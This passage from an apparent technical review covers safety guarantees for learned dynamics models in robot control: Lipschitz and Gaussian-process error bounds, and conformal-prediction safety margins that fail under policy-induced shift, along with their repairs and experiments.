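On a two-dimensional test system with 9,000 training points, ε was 0.215. Over 70 pairs of start and goal, the robot never strayed more than 0.199 from its plan. With a planner that used the same kind of model but ignored the trusted region, it strayed by 8.7 on average. Without the corrective actions, even plans inside the trusted region ended up 12.8 off on average, because the system drifted to the edge of the region and then diverged.

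A simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six controls stayed within about 0.01 of its plans, while the bound was 0.134. The bound was much tighter for a seven-jointed Kuka robot arm moving from below a table to above it. Over 20 plans, the largest deviation was 0.107 against a bound of 0.111, and the arm never hit anything. The collision check tested only a sample of the arm's possible positions within the bound, so the theory didn't rule out a collision.

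These systems are easier than most real machines. The true dynamics had to be deterministic, and the wet-road car, with five state variables and two controls, would not qualify.

### Fewer controls than states, and noise

In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) remove the requirement on the number of controls. They replace the one-step return to the plan with a contracting controller, which would shrink the distance between the real and planned trajectories exponentially if the model had no error. They train networks for both the controller and the measure of distance in which this shrinking holds. Model error pushes the robot away from the plan while contraction pulls it back, and together these effects determine a tube around the plan that the robot cannot leave. The planner requires the whole tube to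 lie inside the trusted region and avoid all obstacles.

The tube's width depends on the local error bound, so plans near accurate data have narrow tubes. Chou and colleagues compared this bound with cruder ones on a simulated car with four state variables, a quadrotor with six and a rope with 22, each with two controls. The table gives the number of trials in which the system left its tube.

| Error bound used by the planner | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65) | Rope (10) |
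|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz bound, inside the region | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside the region | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside the region | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in 65 | 6 |
| Largest training error, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Local Lipschitz bound, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The last row uses the same formula as the first. The formula fails there because the estimate of L came from samples inside the region, and the error can change much faster outside it.

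This method still required noise-free data. With noise, two recordings of almost the same state and action can have different outcomes, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between them gives a very large slope. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) applied the older estimate to a simulated quadrotor with noise, a small real quadrotor and a wheeled Jackal robot. In all three cases the fitted distribution had no upper limit, so L was infinite and planning was impossible.

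Their replacement is a network that predicts the largest error to expect at each state and action. They then use extreme value theory to estimate how far the true error could exceed this prediction anywhere in the region. The guarantee now depends on five estimated constants, so with 99 per cent confidence in each, the joint confidence is 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent. The guarantee also requires bounded noise.

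The Jackal drove on cement with a patch of artificial rough terrain. The team trained the dynamics model on cement only, but trained the error network on data from both surfaces. The planner found no paths across the rough patch because the tubes there became too wide. None of its 24 runs hit an obstacle, while a planner that ignored the tubes hit one in 40 per cent of its runs. So the evidence from real robots supports staying where the error is bounded, but the bound in those experiments does not come from the Lipschitz constant of the error.

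### The Gaussian-process version

A Gaussian process can handle noise and lets the trusted region grow while the machine operates. It is a regression method that returns, for every state and action, a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ that is small near the data and large far from them. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate Gaussian process to predict each coordinate of the next state.

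Their smoothness assumption concerns the true dynamics. A kernel is a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related, and it usually decreases with distance. Each kernel defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and each function in the family has a norm that is larger the higher and steeper the function is. Prajapat and colleagues assume that every coordinate of the true dynamics belongs to such a family and has a norm of at most B, a number the engineers know. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

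$$|f(z)-\mu(z)| \le \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(z)$$

for all states and actions and after every update of the model. The factor √β equals B plus a term that depends on the data and the chosen δ.

In the simplest case, B plays almost the same role as L. With one noise-free measurement, a squared exponential kernel (a common bell-shaped choice) of length scale 1, and B = 1.5, the bound at distance d from the measurement is 1.5 × √(1 − exp(−d²)). At d = 0.1 this is about 0.15, as is the bound from a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. By d = 3 it has levelled off at about 1.5, while the Lipschitz bound has grown to 4.5.

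The machine starts in a known safe set, and a known controller can keep it there under every dynamics function that satisfies the bound. A policy counts as safe if the machine respects its constraints and returns to this set within a fixed number of steps, under every such function and all allowed noise.

To expand the set of policies it can safely use, the machine looks for a safe policy that would reach a poorly known state under at least one of the possible dynamics functions. If it gets there, it collects a useful measurement. If it ends up somewhere else, the prediction was wrong along the way, so the measurements from that stretch are useful too. Either way, the new data rule out some of the functions, and some policies that were too risky become available because they have to be safe under fewer possibilities. For the wet-road car, measurements from taking bends slightly faster could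 rule out the most slippery possibilities and so allow it to take bends somewhat faster still.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine respects its constraints throughout and exploration ends after finitely many rounds. By then, it has found essentially every policy that is safe by a chosen margin and connected to the initial safe policies through other safe ones. It can't discover a safe policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones. Noise also limits how small the margin can be.

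The SageDynX algorithm explores only as far as its task requires. On a simulated drone and car, it accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as either of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored first and then pursued the task.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) extends safe expansion to continuous-time systems with random disturbances. The method estimates the probability that a control keeps the system safe, and tries a new control only if the lower confidence bound on this probability is high enough. It requires at least one control known to be safe and a way to reset the system after each trial. In a two-dimensional test, the strictest setting confined exploration to a small set of controls, and the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities over all controls was 0.70, compared with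 0.002 without restrictions. Most of that error probably comes from underestimating safety, because kernel regression predicts probabilities near zero far from its data.

### Where the smoothness constant comes from

All these guarantees depend on the Lipschitz constant, which data alone can't confirm. Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that the constant is a maximum over the whole space, so samples from part of the space can support a lower confidence bound but not an upper one. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) uses the smallest constant consistent with the data, which approaches the true one as data accumulate but may be too small at any given time.

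Extreme value theory has the same limitation. It assumes that the batches are large enough for their maxima to follow the limiting distribution, and Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that the probability ρ is exact only for infinitely large batches. The goodness-of-fit test can reject a bad fit but can't detect a steep place that wasn't sampled. For one of their robot-arm models, they estimated L from 275 samples. Suppose the error has a sharp spike confined to one thousandth of the region. The chance that 275 independent samples all miss it is 0.999²⁷⁵, or 76 per cent. If they all miss it, the batches would look regular and the estimate of L would be too low.

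More samples help, but each helps less as the number of dimensions grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) shows that n random samples fail to give a good estimate with a worst-case probability of at most 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where d is the dimension, δ the tolerance and κ a constant that depends on d. At δ = 0.1, ignoring the change in κ, each additional dimension requires 100 times as many samples to keep the same bound.

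The Gaussian-process version has the same problem with B, the bound on the RKHS norm, and researchers disagree about whether B or a Lipschitz constant is easier to obtain. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which covers methods that tune a machine by cautious trial and error, reports no practically relevant case in which anyone turned realistic prior knowledge into a numerical value for B. It recommends relying on a Lipschitz constant instead. A follow-up for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), suggests deriving that constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the RKHS norm from data with statistical guarantees, and considers a Lipschitz constant about as difficult to estimate.

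Physical knowledge seems the sounder basis, because it can cover places without data. For the wet-road car, engineers might know how quickly tyre forces can change with speed and steering angle, which limits the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. Adding the learned network's Lipschitz constant to this limit gives a valid upper limit for L. But because a good model changes along with the system, this sum can be far larger than L, and the resulting trusted region may be too small to plan in.

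### Contact

In some systems, no finite constant bounds how fast the error can change. Suppose a gripper moves down towards a table at 1 m/s, and the model predicts 10 milliseconds ahead. From a height of 11 mm the gripper is still moving after that time, but from 9 mm it has hit the table and stopped. A 2 mm difference in height changes the next speed by 1 m/s, a slope of 500 per second. Starting heights of 10.1 and 9.9 mm give a slope of 5,000 per second, and the slope grows without limit as the two heights approach 10 mm from either side. A smooth network can't reproduce this jump in speed, so its error also jumps at 10 mm.

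*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that one pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. Engineers can keep the area around a contact out of the trusted region. That works for a robot arm that should avoid the table, but not for one that has to pick something up from it, or for a walking robot. The kernel methods don't solve this either, since common smooth kernels exclude jumps. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work.

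### How much data the region needs

Even with a known, moderate constant, the bound is useful only near data. Suppose every point of a unit cube should lie within 0.1 of a recorded pair, where distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate (the sup norm). Each pair then covers a stretch of 0.2 along every axis, so covering a cube in d dimensions takes 5ᵈ pairs. The wet-road car, with five state numbers and two controls, needs 5⁷ = 78,125 pairs, or about 13 minutes of recording at 100 per second if every pair falls exactly where it is needed. A 16-dimensional system needs 5¹⁶, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which would take 48 years at the same rate.

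Euclidean distance, which Knuth and colleagues use, makes this worse. In 16 dimensions, a point that differs by 0.1 in every coordinate from the point where the error was recorded is 0.4 away from it. With L = 1.5 and a recorded error of 0.02, the error bound is 0.62 at that distance, compared with 0.17 at a distance of 0.1.

The experiments needed far less data because their trusted regions were narrow corridors. For the rope, which has 24 dimensions of state and action combined, Chou and colleagues used 41,000 points around three demonstrations. The robot could then plan safely, but only near those demonstrations.

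Assuming a smoother system also reduces the amount of data needed. Prajapat and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples that any algorithm needs to guarantee near-optimal control with tolerance ε. For the Matérn kernels, whose smoothness depends on a parameter ν, this minimum includes the factor (B/ε)^(n/ν), where n is the number of state coordinates. With B/ε = 10 and ν = 2.5, the factor is about 250 for 6 coordinates and 2.5 million for 16. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes much smoother functions, the factors are about 12 and 790. Choosing the smoother kernel is safe only if the real system is that smooth.

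### Which shifts the bound survives

The Lipschitz bound applies to each point of the trusted region separately, however often the machine visits it, so it still holds under policy-induced shift. If a planner replaces the careful driver and spends half its time in fast bends, the average error may rise, but the error in each trusted bend stays below the same limit. A planner that searches for the model's mistakes can gain at most ε per step from them. (Separately, Lipschitz constants can also limit how far a change of controller shifts the errors themselves.) The bound gives no usable limit for new inputs outside the region, so the planner rejects them before the machine acts.

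This protection depends on the estimate of L. Random sampling can miss a spike in the error because few samples land there, but a planner may choose actions that lead to the spike if the error makes a plan look good.

A dynamics change breaks the bound even with a perfect L, because the recorded errors describe the old system. If the true dynamics change from f to f′, the limit becomes

$$\|f'(z)-g(z)\| \le \|f'(z)-f(z)\| + L\,\|z-z_0\| + \|e(z_0)\|$$

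and the old data contain no information about the first term. If water on the road moves the car's next position by 0.5, the limit of 0.17 rises to 0.67, while the planner still uses 0.17. Engineers who know a maximum for the change can add it in advance, at the cost of wider tubes. The Jackal avoided the rough patch because the team had recorded data there and the robot's position was part of its state. Had someone moved the patch overnight, the planner would have avoided the old location and driven over the new one.

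Learning during operation doesn't automatically repair this. In the method of Prajapat and colleagues, a dynamics function has to satisfy the current bound and all earlier ones, so the set of possible functions can shrink but never grow. After a change, the true dynamics may lie outside the set, and new data can't bring them back in.

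## A conformal error bound that fails once the controller uses it

A Lipschitz bound stays valid wherever a planner goes inside the trusted region, but engineers can rarely confirm its constant. Conformal prediction gives an error bound without such a constant, and a controller can use that bound as a safety margin. But the margin changes how the controller acts, and the new actions may produce larger errors than the recorded ones used to compute the bound.

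### One margin for a whole run

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, calibrate a single margin for model error that covers a whole run. Their model predicts the rate f̂(x,u) at which the state x changes under an action u, and the model error at any moment is the difference between f̂(x,u) and the true rate f(x,u). They run the machine from many random starting states for a fixed time T and keep only the largest error from each run. They then use the split conformal rule to compute a margin q from these largest errors. In a new run of the same kind, the error stays within q throughout with at least the chosen probability.

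The controller adds q to the condition on its barrier function h. Every action must satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot \hat f(x,u) + \gamma\,h(x) \;\ge\; \|\nabla h(x)\|\,q$$

where ∇h is the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest. With zero on the right-hand side, this is the ordinary barrier condition. An error of size q lowers h fastest when it points directly against the gradient, and the right-hand side is the rate at which h would then fall. As long as the actual error stays within q, the true h falls no faster than γ times its current value. It therefore never drops below h(0)e^(−γt), and the machine stays in the safe set.

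The same margin works for stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the state the machine should settle in and positive everywhere else, and the controller has to make it shrink at a rate of at least c:

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot \hat f(x,u) + c\,V(x) + \|\nabla V(x)\|\,q \;\le\; 0$$

If the calibration runs and the new run come from the same distribution, the machine stays safe for the whole time T with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee holds for any kind of model and any distribution of errors.

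In one simulated test, a car with a target speed of 20 m/s follows another driving at 15 m/s. The barrier function h is the gap between the cars minus the distance the follower covers in one second. Calibration at 95 per cent over five seconds gave q = 0.102, which makes the follower keep about 7 cm of extra distance. Across 30 starting states, h never fell below zero when the controller used this margin, but it did when the same controller ran without it. Tests on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simple car steering round an obstacle showed the same pattern.

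Hsu and Tsukamoto propose a second round of calibration for learned barrier functions, which often satisfy the barrier condition only approximately. This round measures the largest violation in runs of the finished controller and gives a lower limit on h. That limit may be negative, so safety then needs a further check. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the margin directly to the barrier condition by calibrating the error in the condition's left-hand side.

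All of this requires the largest error of the new run to be exchangeable with those of the calibration runs, and Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that it is. They mention weighted conformal prediction as a way to relax the assumption with some loss of coverage. But the new run uses a controller that contains q, which had not been computed before the calibration runs. Engineers cannot fix the controller before calibration either, because it would have to enforce a margin that nobody has computed yet.

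### A filter that makes every run unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a small example to show how badly this can fail. The state is a single number x, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, where u is the action. The true rate is −(1+x)u, so a positive action lowers x when the model predicts it will rise. For any safe x, the size of the model error is (2+x)|u|. Each run starts at a random point between 0 and 1 and lasts two seconds.

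The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3. The true rate is then 0.3(1+x), which is positive, so x only rises and every run is safe. A run that starts at x₀ ends at (1+x₀)e^0.6 − 1, somewhere between 0.82 and 2.64. The error grows with x, so its largest value comes at the end of the run:

$$0.3\,\bigl(1 + (1+x_0)\,e^{0.6}\bigr)$$

This lies between 0.85 and 1.39. Nine tenths of the runs start below x₀ = 0.9, so the 90 per cent quantile is 0.3 × (1 + 1.9 × 1.822) = 1.34. It is the exact quantile of the distribution, so sampling error does not affect what follows.

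Now a safety filter uses 1.34 as its margin, with γ = 0.5 and with −0.3 as the planned action. Since h(x) = x, the barrier condition is

$$u + 0.5\,x \;\ge\; 1.34$$

The planned action fails this condition everywhere between 0 and 1. The filter replaces it with the nearest action that passes, u = 1.34 − 0.5x. This action pushes x safely upwards in the model, but in reality x falls at a rate of at least 1.34 per second. A run that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe set after about 0.63 seconds, and all others leave sooner. None returns, because x keeps falling towards −1.

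| | Calibration policy | Filtered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action for x between 0 and 1 | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| True rate of change of x there | +0.3 to +0.6 | −1.34 to −1.69 |
| Largest error in a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
| Runs that stay safe | 100% | 0% |
| Runs with errors within 1.34 | 90% | 0% |

The error in this system is proportional to the size of the action. The calibration runs used small actions, so their errors were small. The filter has to use actions up to 4.5 times as large to satisfy the margin, and these produce errors about twice the margin.

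The margin causes the harm. With a margin of zero, the filter would apply −0.3 or −0.5x, whichever is larger. Neither is positive anywhere in the safe set, so x would never fall. Recalibrating on the filter's own runs makes the problem worse. The 90 per cent quantile from those runs is 2.73. A filter with that margin produces a quantile of 6.6, and using 6.6 as the next margin produces 17.9.

An engineer who looked at the calibration data would reject this model, because x rose in every run while the model predicted a fall. Conformal prediction uses only the size of the error, so the wrong direction does not affect the margin. The example is artificial, but it proves that a margin calibrated under one controller gives no guarantee in general for the controller that uses it. Any guarantee needs a further assumption about how much the error can change when the controller changes.

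### Bounding how much the next controller can raise the error

The repair supplies that assumption and works in rounds:

1. Run the current controller, which has margin r, from n random starting states and record the largest error of each run.
2. Compute the quantile q of these errors, which is a valid bound for the current controller.
3. Find a number κ such that changing the margin from r to r′ raises the largest error of a run by at most κ|r′ − r|, whatever its starting state.
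4. Choose the smallest new margin r′ that covers both the measured error and the possible increase, r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.
5. Deploy the controller with margin r′ and return to the first step.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the machine has no randomness of its own, so the starting state and the controller determine the whole run. If at least 90 per cent of starting states led to errors within q under the old controller, and no error can grow by more than κ|r′ − r|, then those starting states lead to errors within r′ under the new one. The technique is adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022 for inputs that an attacker may alter by a limited amount. Here the alteration comes from the change of controller instead of an attacker.

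The new margin appears on both sides of the inequality in step 4. For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

$$r' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q < r\\[2ex] \dfrac{q-\kappa r}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q \ge r \end{cases}$$

Suppose κ = 0.3 and the current margin is 2.0. If the runs give q = 1.0, the margin drops only to 1.23, not to 1.0, because a less cautious controller may cause larger errors. If the current margin is 1.0 and the runs give q = 1.2, the margin has to rise to 1.29, and with κ = 0.8 it would have to rise to 2.0.

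If κ is 1 or more, raising the margin by one unit may raise the error by at least as much, in which case a margin that is too small stays too small however much it is raised. In the counterexample κ is at least 3, so the method finds no valid margin and correctly returns none.

Each new margin is valid for κ below 1, but the theorem guarantees that the margins converge only for κ below 1/3. They then approach r*, the margin that equals the error quantile of the controller using it. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to r* by at most 2κ/(1−κ), which is 0.5 for κ = 0.2 and 0.86 for κ = 0.3. If q never differs from the true quantile by more than C, the margin ends up within C/(1−3κ) of r*, which is 10C for κ = 0.3.

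With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of calibration data, the next controller keeps the machine safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. This is stronger than the usual conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets, so it requires a higher quantile. For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 200 runs, q is the 198th smallest error, compared with the 181st under the ordinary rule.

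### The pendulum, the maze and the quadcopter

In simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared three methods of setting the margin. The first calibrates it once and keeps it. The second, a "naive" method, recalibrates every round and uses q directly, without allowing for the change of controller. The third method applies the repair.

The first test was the inverted pendulum from Hsu and Tsukamoto, with a simpler model. After ten rounds the three margins were almost identical, between 0.527 and 0.528. The error stayed within the margin in 98 per cent of runs with the margin calibrated once, 99 per cent with the naive rule and 100 per cent with the repair. All three controllers stabilised the pendulum in every run, while a controller without a margin did so in 36 per cent of runs. Calibrating once was good enough here, so an unmatched margin doesn't always fail.

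In the second test, a robot crossed a maze of 17 circular obstacles in 12 seconds. The model assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. In the simulator, a swirl around each obstacle turns the motion by up to 32 degrees, and the effect fades with distance. Each of the 20 rounds used 200 calibration runs and 500 evaluation runs, and the target coverage was 0.9. In the last round the results were:

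| Margin | Final value | Coverage of the error | Collision-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 0.668 | 100% |
| Naive recalibration | 2.336 | 0.872 | 100% |
| Repair | 2.380 | 0.998 | 100% |

The rounds began with a margin of about 2.75, which came from runs without a margin. With a margin that large, the controller stays well away from the obstacles and the errors are smaller, so its runs gave a margin of only 2.246. Using 2.246 lets the robot pass closer to the obstacles, and the errors exceed the margin in a third of the runs. The repair's first update gives (2.246 + 0.3 × 2.75)/1.3 = 2.36, already close to the final margin. The three final margins differ by only 6 per cent, so coverage in this maze is very sensitive to small changes in the margin.

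All three controllers nevertheless avoided every collision. The margin in the barrier condition covers an error that points straight at an obstacle, and the calibrated quantity is the largest error anywhere along the run. An error can therefore exceed the margin without causing a collision if it occurs in open space or points sideways to an obstacle. The maze results support the claim that the repair keeps the error bound valid, but only the constructed example is evidence that the repair prevents collisions.

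A simulated quadcopter flying between wide columns had the opposite problem. A large margin made it keep braking sharply, which the model predicts poorly, so the errors were larger. The margin of 0.671, calibrated only once, was too large for the corridor, and the quadcopter got stuck. The repair kept lowering the margin as the errors fell, until the quadcopter could fly through.

### What the repair costs

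The number κ is the product of two sensitivities. One is how much the controller's action changes per unit of margin. The other, β_T, is how much the largest error in a run of length T changes per unit of change in the controller:

$$\beta_T = L_{\varepsilon,u} + \bigl(L_{\varepsilon,x} + L_{\varepsilon,u}L_\pi\bigr)\,\frac{L_u}{\Lambda}\,\bigl(e^{\Lambda T}-1\bigr), \qquad \Lambda = L_x + L_u L_\pi$$

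Each L is a Lipschitz constant. L_x and L_u bound how fast the true dynamics change with the state and the action, L_ε,x and L_ε,u do the same for the model error, and L_π bounds how fast the controller's output changes with the state. The conformal margin was attractive because it seemed to need no constants of the unknown system, but the repair requires them, and they are hard to estimate.

The exponential term arises because two runs from the same starting state can drift apart exponentially if their controllers differ slightly. With Λ = 1 per second, the factor e^(ΛT) − 1 is 6.4 when T is two seconds, 147 when it is five and 22,000 when it is ten.

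In the maze, the planned speed is 0.6 times the distance to the goal, so Λ is at least about 0.6 per second. Over 12 seconds the exponential alone exceeds 1,300, and even with favourable values for the other constants the formula puts κ in the hundreds. The experiment used a κ of 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the pendulum and 0.6 for the quadcopter. The measured coverage suggests that 0.3 was large enough in this maze, but the theorem covers the experiment only if 0.3 is an upper limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow β_T to be estimated from data, and the estimate can be far smaller than the formula's value. The confidence in that estimate then limits the confidence in the whole guarantee.

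The repair also needs many runs. The stricter quantile exists only if n is greater than ln(1/δ)/(2α²). For δ = 0.05, that means 150 runs per round at 90 per cent safety and about 15,000 at 99 per cent. The confidence applies to each round separately, so over 20 rounds at 95 per cent each, the chance that every margin is valid could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent.

Every controller in the sequence has to supply its own data, including the first, which has no certificate. In the maze, the starting margin came from a controller that collided in almost three quarters of its runs. Collisions do no damage in a simulator, but engineers working with a real robot would need a cautious first controller that they have other reasons to trust.

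With that much data from every controller, engineers could certify a controller without κ. They could guess a margin, run the controller that uses it 200 times, and accept the margin if the resulting q is no larger. This check requires no Lipschitz constant, and it is valid because the calibration runs and later runs come from the same controller. But it certifies a controller only after 200 runs, whereas the repair uses the Lipschitz constants to certify the next controller before its first run.

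The repaired filter can accept or reject any action, provided that every state has at least one permitted action. This becomes harder to ensure as the margin grows and the motors reach their limits. The margin is also a single number for the whole run, so it doesn't show where the model is accurate, and the filter restricts actions as much in well-known states as in poorly known ones.

The guarantee holds only for the policy-induced shift caused by changing the margin. It requires the starting states to come from the same distribution as before, and κ does not cover changes in the dynamics, such as deeper water on the road.

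### A pedestrian who reacts to the car

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) developed the repair for a related problem. A car plans its path around a pedestrian by predicting where the pedestrian will walk and using a safety radius around that prediction. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new plan changes both the pedestrian's path and the prediction error.

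In the simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly the closer the car comes, and the prediction does not account for this. The first plan uses a very large radius, so the car stays far away and the pedestrian walks almost as predicted. The naive rule therefore sets a small radius for the next plan. That plan brings the car close, the pedestrian steps aside, and coverage drops to almost zero in the early rounds before it recovers. With the repair, the radius shrinks gradually to about 0.78 and coverage stays at the 90 per cent target. Two rules that keep their first calibration have radii of about 0.54 and almost no coverage.

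A second test with five other quadcopters was less revealing. The repair reduced the radius from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, but there were no collisions under any rule, because the other quadcopters had also learned to avoid them.

This version has a stricter starting condition than the later one for barrier controllers, because the first radius must already be safe. The paper suggests choosing a radius large enough for anything the car might do. This version also fixes the car's actions in advance for each round, whereas a barrier controller reacts to the current state. Its Lipschitz constants describe people, so someone has to set a bound on how sharply a pedestrian can react to a car.

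### Limiting the change of policy directly

One can also avoid asking how the system responds to a new controller, and limit how different the new controller may be. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy π₀ with an acceptable risk and a new policy π that promises better performance. Both are probability distributions over actions in a given situation. The combined policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

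$$\min\bigl(\pi(a),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a)\bigr)$$

so a small β keeps it close to the safe policy and a large β lets it follow the new one.

Suppose the careful driver enters bends fast 2 per cent of the time and a planner does so 50 per cent of the time. With β = 5, the weight of fast entry is the smaller of 0.5 and 5 × 0.02, which is 0.1. Slow entry keeps its weight of 0.5. After rescaling, the combined policy enters fast 0.1/0.6 = 17 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of fast entries and no slow ones end in a skid, the overall risk of a skid is 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent without the limit.

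Nobody knows the 30 per cent in advance, so the method estimates the risk from the safe policy's records. It gives each recorded outcome a weight equal to the combined policy's probability of that action divided by the safe policy's. It adds a worst-case term for the next, unseen outcome, then raises β step by step and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance α. For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

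$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced by another. With B = 1, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.069.

This requires no Lipschitz constant of the outside world. The only smoothness condition is that the policy must change smoothly with β, which the formula for the combined policy ensures. But π₀ must actually be safe enough, the probabilities of both policies must be computable, and the distribution of situations must not change. The proof also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

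The last of the three conditions is hard for a moving machine to meet, because its policy changes the situations it encounters. A car that enters one bend faster reaches the next in a different state. Treating the plan for a whole drive as one action would avoid this, but then the safe policy must sometimes produce plans like the new ones. The usual barrier controller has no action probabilities, because it always picks the same action in the same state.

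The experiments were on other problems, choosing which data points to label next and which molecule-like sequences to test. In the sequence task, more than 80 per cent of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon infeasible, while the controlled policies kept that share within their chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60 per cent gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because fewer tests went to infeasible ones. A failed test in that task uses up one evaluation. The guarantee is also only marginal, and Prinster and colleagues note that this makes it less informative about a single action.

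## Planning outside the training data with weighted conformal bounds

A single conformal margin for a whole run is the same size in familiar and unfamiliar states. A robot confined to a trusted region can't leave its training data, but some tasks require it to. For example, if a robot has recordings from both sides of a square but none from the middle, it has to cross the middle to get from one side to the other.

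Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, present CP-SLS-MPC, a planner for use outside the training data. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. The planner computes a separate error bound for each state and action in a plan, giving more weight to errors recorded near that state and action. The robot has to stay further from obstacles where the bound is larger.

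### An error bound with a learned shape

Besides the dynamics model, Srinivasan and colleagues train a second network that outputs a covariance matrix Σ for each state-action pair. The matrix describes an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions) that is longest in the direction where the model tends to err most. For a car, the ellipse might reach 10 cm forwards and 2 cm sideways.

For a planned pair z, each error eᵢ in the calibration data gets the score

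$$s_i = \sqrt{e_i^{\top}\,\Sigma(z)^{-1}\,e_i}$$

This score is the size of the error in units of the ellipse at z. In the example, a 10 cm error scores 1 if it is forwards and 5 if it is sideways. If q is a high quantile of these scores, the error bound is the ellipse scaled by a factor of q.

The second network affects only the shape of the bound. If it doubled the ellipse in every direction, every score would halve, so q would halve too and the bound would stay the same. The bound's size therefore depends on the recorded errors and their weights, and it doesn't grow just because this network predicts large errors in an unfamiliar place.

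### Weights that fade with distance

A calibration point at distance dᵢ from the planned pair gets the weight

$$w_i = \rho^{\,d_i}$$

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. The weighted quantile then works like this:

1. Give the error that is about to occur a weight of 1 and, because nobody knows it yet, treat it as infinite.
2. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
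3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and add up their weights until the sum reaches the chosen level, say 0.9. The score at that point is q.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 calibration points, all at the same distance from the planned pair.

| Distance | Weight of each point | Share of the weight at infinity | 90 per cent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 901st smallest score |
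| 5 | 0.031 | 0.03 | 929th smallest score |
| 6.7 | 0.0096 | 0.09 | 994th smallest score |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.51 | infinite |

At distance 10, the recorded errors hold only 49 per cent of the weight, short of the 90 per cent needed for a finite bound. The bound is therefore infinite and gives no basis for trusting the model there. The same is true at every distance from about 6.8 onwards.

Up to that distance, the bound can increase only to a higher recorded score, so it cannot exceed the largest one. If the model's errors in the unfamiliar region are larger than any recorded error, every finite bound is too small.

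### How the bound shrinks the free space

System level synthesis (SLS) plans a path together with the feedback corrections the robot will make when it drifts off that path. The robot's deviation at any step is the sum of all earlier model errors, each reduced by the corrections made since then. The planner uses the error bounds to compute the largest possible deviation at each step. These deviations define a tube around the path, which has to avoid the obstacles.

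Suppose the model error is at most 10 cm per step and the corrections halve any deviation at each step. The tube's radius is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … cm, which never exceeds 20 cm, so the path must stay at least 1.2 m from the centre of a pillar with a radius of 1 m. If the error bound rises to 20 cm, this minimum distance rises to 1.4 m. If the bound is infinite, no path is allowed. Srinivasan and colleagues specify no fallback policy for that case, so engineers would have to add one.

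After each step, the robot adds the error it just observed to the calibration data. These errors come from nearby states, so their weights are close to 1.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved what this kind of weighted quantile guarantees when the data are not exchangeable. For weights fixed in advance,

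$$\Pr[\,s_{\text{new}} \le q\,] \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i}\tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(S, S^{i})$$

Here α is the permitted miss rate, w̃ᵢ are the weights divided by their total, and S is the list of all scores, including the new one. Sⁱ is S with the new score and the i-th score swapped. The total-variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

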